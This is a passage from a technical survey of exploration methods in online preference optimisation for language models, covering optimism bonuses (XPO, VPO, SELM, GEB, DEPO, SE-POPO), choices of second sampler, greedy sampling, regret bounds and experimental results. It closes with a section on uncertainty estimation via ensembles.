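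| XPO | α · Σ log π(y′\|x), over the second responses so far | The second sampler, normally π_ref |

SELM derives its term by replacing the expected reward in J with the expected reward margin over a response from π_ref, which is equivalent to calibrating on π_ref. XPO already draws the second response of each pair from π_ref, so its term needs no extra samples. XPO's α applies to each pair, so after t rounds it corresponds to a VPO weight of αt/β.

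In theory, XPO solves the two-response problem quickly. If both responses in the first pair are A, the loss is α log π(A) plus a constant, and its exact minimiser makes A as improbable as the policy class allows. The second round therefore produces B, whereas online DPO would typically take thousands of rounds to do so.

### The guarantee for XPO

Xie and colleagues' proof starts from an identity. Let e(x, y) be the error in a policy's implicit reward, meaning the implicit reward minus the true one, and let π* be the optimal policy. For any policy π,

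J(π*) − J(π) = β · E_ref[log π − log π*] + E_π[e] − E_ref[e],

where the subscripts show which policy the responses come from. The first term on the right is the one that optimism reduces. At π = π* it is zero, so a policy that minimises it has no need to leave it positive. The other two terms together are the error in the fitted gap between a response from π and a response from π_ref. The preference loss controls that error if labellers have compared such pairs, which is the reason XPO samples them.

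One difficulty remains. The labels come from earlier policies, and a new policy may produce responses that none of them did. The guarantee therefore depends on the coverability coefficient,

C = min over μ of the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x),

where the largest value is over all responses and all policies in the class, and μ can be any distribution. If C is small, some single distribution covers everything that any policy in the class might do, so new policies cannot keep producing surprises. The algorithm does not need to know μ.

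With two responses, a μ that gives each a probability of one half shows that C is at most 2. Using π_ref in place of μ would give 22,000 in the first example above. This is how XPO avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β that appears both in the lower bound for online DPO and in the regret bound for VPO. If the class contains π* and its policies' log-ratios to π_ref are bounded, the shortfall of the best policy found in T rounds is at most of order

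(V + R) · e^(2R) · √(C · log|Π| / T),

leaving out logarithms of T. R is the range of the true rewards, V bounds the implicit rewards and |Π| is the number of policies in the class.

The condition on C is hard to meet for language models. If the policy class contains, for each of N responses, a policy that nearly always produces it, C is about N and optimism amounts to trying the responses one by one. The guarantee is useful only if the policies share enough structure that comparing a few responses determines the rewards of many. The factor e^(2R) also remains. Removing it requires both a different bonus, such as the preference-based one in SE-POPO, and a different second sampler.

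The optimism term can also make the loss harder to minimise. J*(r) is convex in the rewards, so subtracting it can make the loss non-convex even when rewards are linear. In the two-response case, this reduces the curvature by απ(A)π(B)/β, which grows as β shrinks. Xie and colleagues expect the minimisation to become harder for small β, where exploration matters most. In the first example, the exact minimiser jumps to B after one comparison of A with itself, but the gradient with respect to B's log-odds is proportional to π(B), which is 0.000045, so gradient descent would hardly move.

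### The experiments of 2024

Xie and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using a preference model to label a large batch of pairs in each round. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are chat benchmarks in which another language model judges the answers, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
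| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| DPO, three rounds | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, three rounds | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the best and worst of eight responses | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

XPO beat plain DPO on all three, and it used a quarter as many generated responses as the model in the last row. But Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can move the chat results by three or four points, which is more than XPO's lead on either chat benchmark. *Self-Exploring Language Models* reports consistent gains on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, with Zephyr-7B-SFT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All of these models are small and old by late 2026, so the results mainly show how the methods started.

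### The objection that the term does nothing

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, a paper published at ICLR 2026, argue that the theory behind these methods fails. They consider the loss L(r) − κJ*(r), where κ plays the role of α, and prove that it leads to the same policies as the plain preference loss. The proof replaces r with the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref). For each prompt, J*(r) then becomes

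β log Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = β log 1 = 0.

The term vanishes, so it cannot encourage exploration.

This argument leaves out calibration. Any reward function is the implicit reward of its optimal policy plus some constant c(x) for each prompt, so

L(r) − κJ*(r) = L_DPO(π) − κ · E[c(x)].

If nothing links the constants c(x) to the policy, the extra term changes only the constants, and the policy stays the same. The lemma is right about this, but the loss then has no minimum, which is why the monograph by Chen and colleagues calls the uncalibrated J*(r) improper as a regulariser. Li and colleagues' substitution sets c(x) to zero. Calibration instead requires the average of c(x) to equal −β · E[log(π/π_ref)] over responses from π_cal, which makes the term depend on the policy. In the table for two responses, the term raised the fitted gap from 0 to 0.09 after ten labels. Because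 of this dependence, the lemma does not apply to VPO as Cen and colleagues define it, or to SELM, which subtracts the average reward under π_ref.

Li and colleagues extend the argument to other measures of divergence from π_ref, such as the forward KL divergence and the Hellinger distance. They find that the term does have an effect with these measures, but a harmful one, because it pulls the policy back towards π_ref. Calibration on π_ref reverses this conclusion too. If the rewards average zero under π_ref, then π_ref has a value of zero, whatever the divergence. The best value J*(r) is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when π_ref is already optimal, so raising it cannot favour a return to π_ref.

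They discuss calibration in an appendix, and one of their criticisms there has some merit. Practical versions of VPO average over rejected responses instead of responses from a fixed calibration policy, π_cal. The theory requires a calibration policy that does not depend on the labels, but which responses are rejected does depend on them. DPO already lowers the probability of rejected responses, so a gain from this version of VPO might not come from exploration.

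Li and colleagues concede in the appendix that the losses used in practice remain effective. Their framework, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), includes the implemented terms of SELM, XPO and VPO as special cases, so the dispute is mostly about the derivation.

### Which responses a bonus favours

GEB starts from the condition that any exploratory bonus should give a larger incentive to raise a response's probability if earlier policies produced that response less often. In practice, π_ref stands in for the earlier policies. Under the usual KL penalty, the general formula reduces to an average of u over responses from π_ref, where u can be any suitable decreasing function of π(y|x). Li and colleagues test −π, 1/π and arctanh(1 − π) for u, up to constants. The bonus in SELM and XPO corresponds to u = −log π.

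In the condition, π is fixed and π_ref varies. Training usually begins with the two equal, though, and the results differ in that case. The next table shows how fast each bonus changes as π(y|x) increases from that starting point, for a common response and a rare one.

| Function averaged over π_ref | Rate of change | Common response (0.5) | Rare response (0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log π | −1 | −1 | −1 |
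| −π | −π_ref | −0.5 | −0.001 |
| 1/π | −1/π_ref | −2 | −1,000 |
| arctanh(1 − π) | −1/(2 − π_ref) | −0.67 | −0.50 |

Because probabilities must add up to one, only the differences between the responses' rates matter, and a bonus moves probability towards the response with the less negative rate. The bonus in SELM and XPO initially favours no response, but it amplifies any departure from π_ref caused by the labels or sampling noise. Two of the new bonuses favour the rare response, as intended, but 1/π initially moves probability away from that response despite satisfying the condition. Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected responses, which limits the harm because labellers seldom reject an excellent response.

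The formulas also need rescaling before they are useful on whole responses, because long responses have very small probabilities. If each token in a 200-token response has a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. At that scale, −π has almost no gradient and 1/π has an enormous one.

### GEB's results

Li and colleagues compared the methods over three rounds of training, with a reward model as the labeller. The figures are win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts, using the KL penalty.

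| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 73.1 | 78.4 |
| VPO | 71.6 | 78.6 |
| XPO | 72.4 | 79.7 |
| SELM | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| GEB, −π | 74.3 | 81.0 |
| GEB, 1/π | 74.8 | 80.0 |
| GEB, arctanh(1 − π) | 75.0 | 79.7 |

On Llama-3-8B, VPO and XPO did worse than DPO, which has no optimism term, although XPO's average reward was slightly higher than DPO's. On Mistral, SELM was the method that did worse than DPO. Li and colleagues also trained with the uncalibrated term, and under the KL penalty it gave the same figures as DPO, as expected from their lemma.

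Most of these differences are close to the noise. When Li and colleagues ran DPO and the GEB variants five times each, the standard deviation of the win rate was about one point. They did not repeat SELM, XPO or VPO, so XPO's deficit of 0.7 points on Llama means little. The main results also use the best of several bonus weights, an advantage plain DPO lacks because it has no bonus to tune. In the repeated runs, which are better evidence, the GEB variants led DPO by 2.1 to 3.1 points on Mistral and by 1.0 to 1.7 points on Llama, though the smallest Llama lead was not statistically significant.

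Their test on hard mathematics problems is closer to the case exploration is meant for. They started with about 17,000 problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, which left 12,000. They used an answer-checking program as the labeller. They measured how often at least one of sixteen attempts at a benchmark problem was correct. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, this rate rose from 23.2% with DPO to between 28.2% and 29.5% with GEB. On OlympiadBench it rose from 57.8% to between 64.6% and 65.8%.

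DPO and GEB differed most clearly on a simulated problem with 1,000 responses, where the best response started with a very low probability. DPO settled on an inferior response, while all three GEB variants found the best one. In the chat experiments, however, the variety of word sequences in the sampled responses hardly changed, which suggests that the bonuses added little exploration.

### Building the bonus from past comparisons

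None of these terms takes account of which comparisons people have already made, except through the labels' effect on the fit. Zhang and colleagues add that information in data-dependent exploration for preference optimisation, or DEPO, published in May 2026. With z again standing for the difference in features, let

V = λI + Σ z zᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, λ is a small positive constant and the sum runs over all past comparisons. DEPO's measure of doubt about a new pair is

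b = s · √(zᵀV⁻¹z),

where s sets the scale. This is the coverage term from the error bounds for linear rewards, rescaled. The bonus is the average of σ(Δ + b), with Δ the fitted gap between a response from the policy and one from the second sampler. It is an optimistic estimate of how often the policy's response would win.

Zhang and colleagues compute a response's features by averaging the reference model's last hidden layer over the response's tokens and randomly projecting the result onto 512 dimensions. After each comparison, they update V⁻¹ with a short formula instead of inverting V again, so the update takes little compute.

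They prove a regret bound whose exploration part grows like d√T for d features, or like √(dT/η) if the sampled pairs are diverse. Here η is a lower limit on the average squared component of z in every direction, given the past. Diversity does not improve the rate, although they present the second form as potentially tighter. They assume that z has a length of at most 1, so its average squared components in d perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. This means that η cannot exceed 1/d, and the second form is at least d√T.

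The practical version is a rougher approximation than the theory suggests. It computes the bonus only on pairs people have already compared, where b does not depend on the policy. Changing b therefore only shifts the point on the logistic curve where training evaluates the slope. Zhang and colleagues choose s so that b is about 0.02 for a typical pair, which changes the slope by at most 2%. The effect is larger for pairs in poorly covered directions, but it seems unlikely to account for much of DEPO's advantage. The printed objective also gives the second response's log-ratio a positive sign, whereas its sign in the exact bonus is negative. If this is not a misprint, the term raises the probability of responses that VPO and XPO would make less likely.

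DEPO nevertheless came first in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests. They trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds with each method, using the same preference model and sampling setup. The coding column comes from a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, in which the program that passed more test cases won the comparison.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate on held-out prompts | Effective dimension of compared pairs | LiveCodeBench, medium problems |
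|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 | 72.5 | 0.73 | 14.5 |
| XPO | 38.2 | 72.9 | 0.75 | 15.2 |
| SE-POPO | 40.1 | 73.2 | 0.77 | 15.0 |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 74.1 | 0.81 | 18.8 |

The effective dimension is 1 if the compared pairs differ equally in all directions and close to 0 if they differ in only a few. DEPO's bonus is meant to make pairs more varied, and its pairs were the most varied. The reported spread on AlpacaEval 2 is about 0.6 points, so DEPO's 5.4-point lead over DPO there is much larger than the noise, but its 1.6-point lead on held-out prompts is less certain. XPO also beat DPO in this comparison, by about the same margin on AlpacaEval 2 as in 2024.

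The weight on the bonus, α, needs careful tuning. DEPO achieved a win rate of 74.1% on held-out prompts with α = √T. Doubling α lowered the win rate to 72.4%, and dividing α by ten lowered it to 72.2%, both slightly below plain DPO.

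## Which policies should supply the next pair of responses

An optimism term changes the policy that supplies one of the two responses, but a label is informative only about the gap between that response and the one shown beside it. Published methods take the other response from one of four sources:

- the current policy again, as in VPO and online DPO
- the reference policy, as in XPO
- the policy from the previous round
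- a second sampler that stays fixed for many rounds before a better policy replaces it.

Drawing the second response in each pair from the current policy or the reference policy can waste exponentially many labels, even with an optimism term in the loss. Li and Yan (2025) prove this in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, using two small problems with three responses and no prompts.

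### Both responses from the current policy

Suppose the responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and π_ref gives each a probability of one third. Fitted rewards can range from 0 to r_max. VPO starts from π_ref and draws both responses from its current policy. Its calibration policy puts more than half of its probability on A.

With probability 4/9, the first pair does not include A. The label then depends at most on the gap between the rewards of B and C, so the preference loss does not constrain A's reward, and the optimism term determines it. That term grows with the best policy's lead over the calibration policy. Because the calibration policy mostly produces A, the term is largest when A's reward is 0 and the higher of the other two rewards is r_max. The next policy then produces A with probability below e^(−r_max/β), so the next pair almost certainly excludes A too.

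The uncertainty is in the gaps between A and the other two responses, and comparing B with C cannot reduce it. Li and Yan prove that, for every α, if r_max/β is at least 3, then with probability at least 4/(9e), or about 16%, every policy from round 2 to round ½e^(r_max/β) falls short of the best value by at least 1/2. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the result covers about 11,000 rounds, and the shortfall is at least 0.93.

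The failure depends on the calibration policy, which VPO does not specify. With a uniform calibration policy, once labels have shown that B and C are about equal, raising A's reward alone increases the optimism term more than raising B's and C's together does. The next policy would favour A, and labellers would soon compare it with another response. The example shows only that VPO can fail badly, not how often it does.

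### The reference policy as a fixed opponent

One fix is to draw the second response from the calibration policy, so that the labels provide data on the reward gaps that the optimism term enlarges. XPO does this, using π_ref as the calibration policy. But if π_ref is much worse than the current policy, its responses lose almost every comparison, and the labels add little information.

Li and Yan give an example of this in which π_ref nearly always produces a poor response, A, and produces B and C with probability 1/κ each. The true rewards are 0 for A, r_max for B and r_max − 2 for C. With κ = 1,000, r_max = 10 and β = 0.1, if B and C have won all their comparisons with A, the fit gives A a reward of 0 and both B and C the maximum of 10. The policy then produces B and C equally often, although C's true reward is lower by 2, and the policy's value is about 0.93 below the best value.

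Only labels that distinguish B from C can correct this. A beats C about once in 3,000 comparisons and beats B about once in 22,000, so comparisons with A hardly help to distinguish them. Labellers see B and C together in only about one round in 1,000. If both responses came from the current policy, half of the pairs would contain B and C, and B would win 88% of those.

Li and Yan's general result assumes that β is at most 1 and κ is at most e^(r_max/β). It covers every round after the first until round κ or round ½e^(r_max), whichever comes sooner. They show that, with probability at least 1/64, every policy in that period falls short by at least 0.01. The guaranteed shortfall is small because it has to hold in all these cases, and the actual shortfall can be far larger, as the example shows.

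### The previous policy as a moving opponent

Li and Yan's own algorithm updates the second sampler and the calibration policy in every round. Round t has three steps:

1. Draw one response from the current policy, π_t, and one from the previous policy, π_(t−1), and ask a labeller to compare them.
2. Fit the rewards by minimising L(r) − α_t J*(r), with π_t as the calibration policy.
3. Take the optimal policy for those rewards as π_(t+1).

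In the next round, labellers compare responses from π_(t+1) with responses from π_t. The optimism term has just favoured a large gap between these two policies, so the labels test that gap directly. Using π_t also avoids the lopsided comparisons with π_ref, because π_t becomes stronger as the policy improves.

In the problem where A has a reward of 1, suppose that π_t produces only B and C. Raising the rewards of B and C together no longer increases the optimism term, because they are now the baseline, but raising A's reward does. The next policy therefore favours A, and labellers compare A with a B or C from π_t. A wins 73% of these comparisons, so a modest number of labels is enough to show that its reward is higher.

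Li and Yan bound the algorithm's regret over T rounds by

(τ + κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2))) × a polynomial in the number of responses, r_max and log T.

The constants τ and κ describe how closely π_ref agrees with the labellers. Whenever one response's true reward exceeds another's by at least ln τ, π_ref must give the better response at least 1/κ times the other's probability. The exponent of T is 0.52 for β = 0.1 and 0.67 for β = 1, slightly worse than the usual 0.5, but the bound has no factor such as e^(r_max/β).

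The factor κ^β is about 2 when κ = 1,000 and β = 0.1, but it can be much larger if π_ref almost never produces the good responses. It equals e^(r_max) when κ = e^(r_max/β), the largest value allowed in the example with the weak reference policy. The bound is polynomial in κ, as Li and Yan say, but κ may be exponentially large in r_max/β.

The proof also covers only a finite set of responses without prompts. For β = 0, the bound grows with the square of the number of responses. With ten responses and r_max = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it guarantees an average shortfall below 0.1 only after 1.7 million rounds. A language model has so many possible responses that the bound gives no useful guarantee. The argument for matching the sampler to the optimism term does not depend on the number of responses, so it may still apply to language models.

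### A second sampler refreshed at intervals

Chen, Chen and colleagues replace the second sampler less often. Their algorithm, SE-POPO (Self-Exploring Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization), runs in intervals of T rounds. Within an interval, the current policy supplies the first response and a fixed sampler, π_sam, supplies the second. In the first interval, π_sam is π_ref. After each interval, it becomes a uniform mixture of the policies from that interval's T rounds.

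The optimism term is different too. It is a bonus for a high win rate against π_sam instead of a high value:

G(r) = E[σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))],

where y comes from the optimal policy for r and y′ from π_sam. This is a predicted win rate, so it always lies between 0 and 1. It depends only on reward gaps and therefore needs no calibration policy.

Within an interval, the guarantee bounds preference regret, which in each round is the best response's true win rate against π_sam minus the current policy's. Because labels measure win rates directly, the bound has no exponential factor in the reward range. Apart from logarithms and a term proportional to β, it grows as √(dT) for d features.

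The remaining task is to turn a small preference regret into a small shortfall in reward, and how well this works depends on the second response. For example, the best response might have a reward of 6 while the current policy produces one with a reward of 5.

| Reward of second response | Best response wins | Current response wins | Difference in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 0.4 points |
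| 2 | 98.2% | 95.3% | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 15.0 points |
| 5 | 73.1% | 50.0% | 23.1 points |

The shortfall in reward is 1 in every row, but it is over fifty times as visible in the last row as in the first.

Chen, Chen and colleagues' lemma makes this precise. Let R be the reward range and y* the best response. If y is at most 1 better than the second response y′, then

r(x, y*) − r(x, y) ≤ 20R · [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

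The proof considers three cases, based on how often y and y* beat y′. The reward of y exceeds that of y′ by at most 1, so y wins less than 75% of the time. If y* wins more than 80% of the time, the two win rates differ by at least 1/20, and the inequality holds because the reward gap cannot exceed R. If y wins less than 45% of the time, the win rates again differ by at least 1/20, because y* always wins at least half the time. Otherwise, both responses have rewards close to that of y′, where the logistic curve is steep enough that converting win rates into rewards does not introduce a large factor.

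The lemma is useful only once π_sam is good, and π_ref may be worse than the best policy by as much as R, so running a single interval against π_ref would bring back the exponential factor. But comparisons with a poor π_sam can still improve the policy by a constant amount. If y* beats π_sam almost every time, a policy with nearly the same win rate must also be clearly better than π_sam. With high probability, each interval therefore reduces the maximum distance to the best response by about 1. About R intervals bring it down to 1, and the lemma then applies to the final interval.

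SE-POPO's bound on the total number of labels for a shortfall of ε is of order dR⁷/ε², ignoring logarithms. XPO's bound, converted into a number of labels, contains e^(4R). At R = 6, R⁷ is about 280,000 and e^(4R) is about 26 billion. The comparison is rough because the bounds have other factors and concern different objectives. XPO's objective includes the KL penalty, whereas SE-POPO's measures reward alone and requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T. SE-POPO's main proof also assumes that choice probabilities are linear in known features, although an appendix extends it to more general classes.

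### What the SE-POPO experiments tested

Computing G(r) requires new samples from the policy at every training step, which Chen, Chen and colleagues found too slow. They drop the reward of the policy's own response and use

E[σ(−β log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)))], with y′ from π_sam.

They prove that this term differs from G(r) by at most β/2 times the KL divergence between the policy with the highest fitted reward and π_ref. Like XPO's term, it lowers the probability of second responses, but it levels off as that probability approaches zero, whereas XPO's can fall without limit.

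Llama-3-8B-SFT was trained for three rounds with a reward model as the labeller. The same reward model judged the results in the first two columns of the table, and a different judge scored the other benchmarks.

| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.4 | 91.3 | 36.1 | 8.28 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0 | 91.8 | 38.2 | 8.21 | 2,346 |
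| SE-POPO | 73.3 | 92.4 | 40.1 | 8.39 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO came first on all four measures, but it led XPO by only 0.3 points on held-out prompts, and the table doesn't show how much results varied across repeated runs. On AlpacaEval 2, it scored slightly above Llama-3-405B-Instruct (39.3), a model about fifty times larger. But Chen, Chen and colleagues chose the bonus weights by performance on AlpacaEval, which favours both exploratory methods there. The three AlpacaEval 2 scores match those in Zhang and colleagues' comparison with DEPO to one decimal place, so the two comparisons are probably not independent.

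More importantly, these runs did not test the interval scheme. All three methods drew both responses from the current policy and updated the reference policy to the latest policy after each round. They differed only in the bonus, which had zero weight in the third round for both XPO and SE-POPO. The results therefore support at most the preference-based bonus, not the theory about when to refresh the second sampler.

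A separate experiment did vary the second sampler. It used DPO without a bonus and measured win rates against the starting model.

| Second response from | Win rate, round 2 | Win rate, round 3 | Average reward, round 2 | Average reward, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 87.0 | 91.2 | −3.35 | −0.02 |
| π_ref | 86.8 | 89.4 | −4.09 | −2.63 |

(The original table gives the two third-round rewards the other way round, which contradicts both the accompanying discussion and the main results for DPO.)

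The two samplers had similar win rates after two rounds, but the policy trained against π_ref then improved much less. This is expected if comparisons with a weak opponent stop producing useful labels. It is the most direct evidence here against using a fixed reference policy, although it comes from one model and a simulated labeller.

### Greedy sampling

In the NeurIPS paper *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that a fixed reference policy can work without any optimism term, even though the preceding results make it look like a poor choice. They fit the rewards by ordinary maximum likelihood and directly use the optimal policy for those rewards, which they call greedy sampling. The first response comes from that policy and the second from π_ref. When the true rewards are between 0 and 1, regret grows as log T, which is much slower than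 √T.

The proof relies on two effects of the KL penalty. First, the penalty makes the shortfall depend on the square of the reward error. Small changes to the optimal policy have no first-order effect on the objective, so halving the reward error cuts the shortfall to about a quarter. The squared error falls roughly as 1/t after t labels, and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is about log T, so the total shortfall over T labels grows roughly as log T. Without the penalty, the shortfall can be proportional to the error itself, and the total can then grow as √T.

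The penalty also keeps every candidate policy random. The optimal policy is π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). With rewards between 0 and 1, both the exponential and Z(x) lie between 1 and e^(1/β), so

e^(−1/β) ≤ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ e^(1/β).

The policy keeps a nonzero probability on every response that π_ref can produce, however wrong the fitted reward model is. It will eventually sample each such response again, and the new labels will correct the fit.

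This can take a very long time. The ratio between two such policies can reach e^(2/β), and this factor appears in the regret bound. Wu, Yang and colleagues give the bound's constant as 4e^(2/β+1)/β, apart from the complexity of the reward class and a logarithm.

| β | Maximum ratio to π_ref | Constant in the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 80 |
| 1/2 | 7.4 | 1,190 |
| 1/3 | 20 | 13,200 |
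| 1/10 | 22,000 | 53 billion |

(One step of the proof seems to omit a square when it converts probability errors into reward errors. Restoring it would make each constant about five times larger.)

No policy in the class can fall short by more than 2 in a round, so at β = 0.1 the bound is uninformative for tens of billions of rounds. Li and Yan cite values of β around 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT. If the rewards range over R instead of 1, the exponent becomes 2R/β, and the flatness of the logistic curve contributes another factor that is exponential in R.

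This is why the result does not conflict with Li and Yan's lower bounds. Greedy sampling also does badly on the problem with the weak reference policy. As long as B and C win every comparison with A, maximum likelihood gives both the highest permitted reward, with or without optimism. With r_max = 10 and β = 0.1, that can last for 1,000 rounds, which the greedy bound allows because its factor e^(2R/β) is e^200. The lower bound applies to the early rounds, before the log T growth begins, and that early period may be exponentially long. In the other problem, π_ref is uniform, so the second response is A in a third of the rounds and greedy sampling soon finds it.

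Wu, Yang and colleagues leave open whether the exponential dependence on 1/β is necessary. The earlier two-response problem suggests that some of it is. In that problem, π_ref produces the better response with probability e^(−1/(2β)). If the fit gives both responses equal rewards until labellers compare them, greedy sampling keeps using π_ref and loses about 1/2 in every round until the better response appears. This takes ½e^(1/(2β)) rounds on average.

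The simulations used settings where these factors are mild, with six responses and β = 1 in the main comparison. Greedy sampling performed much like two optimistic methods, though its regret was slightly higher as the rounds went on. Further runs with β at 1/2 and 1/3 also converged. Greedy sampling is therefore a reasonable choice when π_ref already produces good responses fairly often and the penalty keeps the policy close to it. It also avoids the extra computation that an optimism term requires.

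The result extends to preferences that no reward function can represent. In this case, the algorithm fits a preference model and uses the policy that no other policy can beat under that model, after allowing for the KL penalties. Regret again grows as log T, but the constant in the proof grows like e^(9/β).

### Other penalties and two further sampling schemes

The same squared-error argument works for penalties other than the KL divergence. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) extend it in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, published in May 2026. An f-divergence measures the difference between two policies by averaging f(u) over responses from π_ref, where u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the usual KL penalty. For suitable f, the optimal policy is

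π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · h((r(x, y) − λ(x))/β),

where h is the inverse of the derivative f′, and λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.

One of their schemes compares the current policy with the previous one, as Li and Yan's does. It fits the rewards by maximum likelihood and adds a bonus to each response. The bonus is large if reward functions that agree on past comparisons could still differ on the gap in reward between that response and those of the current policy. The next round compares the new policy with the current one, so it again tests the gaps that received the bonus.

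For rewards between 0 and 1, regret grows as log T, multiplied by 1/β and by the largest value of h′/h, which is 1 with the KL penalty. The bound therefore has no factor of e^(2/β), which greedy sampling incurs because it does not use optimism. A wider reward range would still add a factor exponential in R because of the logistic curve. The next table compares the guarantees, omitting logarithms except where they multiply 1/T.

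| Second response from | Method | Shortfall after T rounds | Exponential factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | VPO | 1/√T | In R and R/β |
| π_ref | XPO | 1/√T | In R |
| π_ref | Greedy sampling | (log T)/T | In R and R/β |
| Previous policy | Li and Yan | T^(−1/(β+2)) | None if κ^β is moderate |
| Previous policy | Wu, Shi and colleagues | (log T)/T | In R |
| Sampler refreshed at intervals | SE-POPO | 1/√T | None |

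Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factors inevitably means a slower rate in T. Wu, Shi and colleagues show that a fast rate is compatible with avoiding an exponential factor in 1/β, but they fix the reward range, so their result does not refute the conjecture. Their bonus also requires a search over reward functions in every round, which is difficult when the reward model is a neural network.

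The penalty affects the bound through the ratio h′/h = 1/(u f″(u)). For the KL penalty, this ratio is 1 at every u. For f(u) = u log u + (u − 1)², it is 1/(1 + 2u), which is always below 1. For the forward KL divergence, f(u) = −log u and the ratio is u, so the constant equals the largest factor by which the policy raises any response's probability.

Wu, Shi and colleagues conclude that the mixed penalty has a tighter bound than KL. The improvement is at most threefold, because probabilities add up to one, so some response must have u ≤ 1. Changing f also changes the objective, so a smaller shortfall under one penalty does not necessarily mean better responses.

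The other scheme does not search for a bonus. It samples from a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) · h′, where h′ is evaluated at the same point as h in the optimal policy. This policy favours responses whose probabilities would change most if their fitted rewards were slightly wrong. The scheme then draws pairs and weights prompts as T-PILAF does, but with this policy as the base instead of π. With the KL penalty, h′ equals h, so the two schemes coincide.

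With the mixed penalty, h′ is u/(1 + 2u). If two responses are equally likely under π_ref, and the trained policy produces the first ten times as often as π_ref does and the second just as often as π_ref does, then the base policy produces the first only 1.4 times as often as the second, compared with ten times for the trained policy. The shortfall of the final policy falls as 1/T once T is large enough, but this guarantee does not limit the regret from earlier policies.

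In simulations with ten responses and linear rewards, the scheme based on h′ did better than the one with the bonus. Greedy sampling was also competitive, which Wu, Shi and colleagues attribute to the randomness that the penalty gives the fitted policy.

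## Choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty

After choosing the policy that supplies the responses, developers can also choose which responses to compare. If the policy writes 100 responses to a prompt, there are 4,950 possible pairs, and scoring every response with a reward model costs far less than asking a person about one pair. But picking a useful pair requires knowing how uncertain the fitted rewards are, which a single score per response does not show.

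### Linear rewards

For linear rewards, the curvature of the preference loss provides a measure of uncertainty. Let H be the Hessian plus a small multiple of the identity, λI, and let z be a pair's difference in features. The fitted gap then has a variance of approximately

s² = zᵀH⁻¹z.

A label on this pair adds w z zᵀ to H, where w = p(1 − p), and lowers the variance from s² to s²/(1 + ws²). If s² = 4 and the responses are evenly matched (p = 1/2), the first label lowers the variance to 2, the second to 1.33 and the third to 1.

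Das and colleagues' Active Preference Optimization (APO) searches all prompts and all pairs of responses for the largest s. Each label multiplies the determinant of H by 1 + ws². With d features and no response's feature vector longer than 1, T labels can multiply the determinant by at most (1 + T/(λd))^d. The average of ws² over the chosen pairs therefore falls roughly as d/T, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Because APO always chooses the most uncertain pair, the rest of the pool cannot be much more uncertain, and the error in every gap shrinks roughly as √(d/T).

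D-optimal design, a standard criterion in statistics, picks the pair that increases the determinant most, which is the one with the largest ws². The factor w lowers this value for pairs whose outcome is already predictable, so they are less likely to be picked.

### Ensembles and epistemic neural networks

The matrix H is impractical for a large network, because with a million trainable weights it would have a trillion entries. An ensemble avoids the need for H by fitting several reward models to the same labels from different random starting points. Each model is one plausible reward function, and the spread of their predictions measures the uncertainty.

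An epistemic neural network is a more general version. It takes a random index k as an extra input, and each value of k gives a different reward function, r(x, y | k). In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, k selects one of ten small heads on top of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model.

The heads should agree where labels constrain them and differ elsewhere. A penalty that pulls each head towards its own random initial weights helps. Suppose three heads start with reward gaps of −1, 0 and 1 between A and B, and each head's loss includes half the squared distance from its starting gap. With no labels, the gaps don't change. If A wins 7 of 10 comparisons, they become 0.29, 0.58 and 0.90. If A wins 70 of 100, they become 0.76, 0.81 and 0.85.

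Another design adds a fixed random network, called a prior function, to each head. Training adjusts only the rest of the head, which learns to offset the prior function on labelled pairs. Training doesn't push it to do this on unfamiliar pairs, so the heads' random differences remain there.

Small heads on a shared model save a lot of memory. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten separate reward models built on Gemma 2B take up about 90 gigabytes, while ten heads on one shared copy take up 9.3. The rewards in that ensemble differed by more than a constant offset. This matters because an offset alone would make individual rewards look uncertain without making the gaps between them uncertain.

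### Errors that every head shares

The heads can all be wrong in the same way. If a frozen backbone gives two responses identical features, every head gives both the same reward, and the ensemble's estimated uncertainty about the gap is zero. This could happen when two answers differ only in whether a citation is genuine and the backbone's features don't capture that difference. The linear formula fails too, because z is zero.

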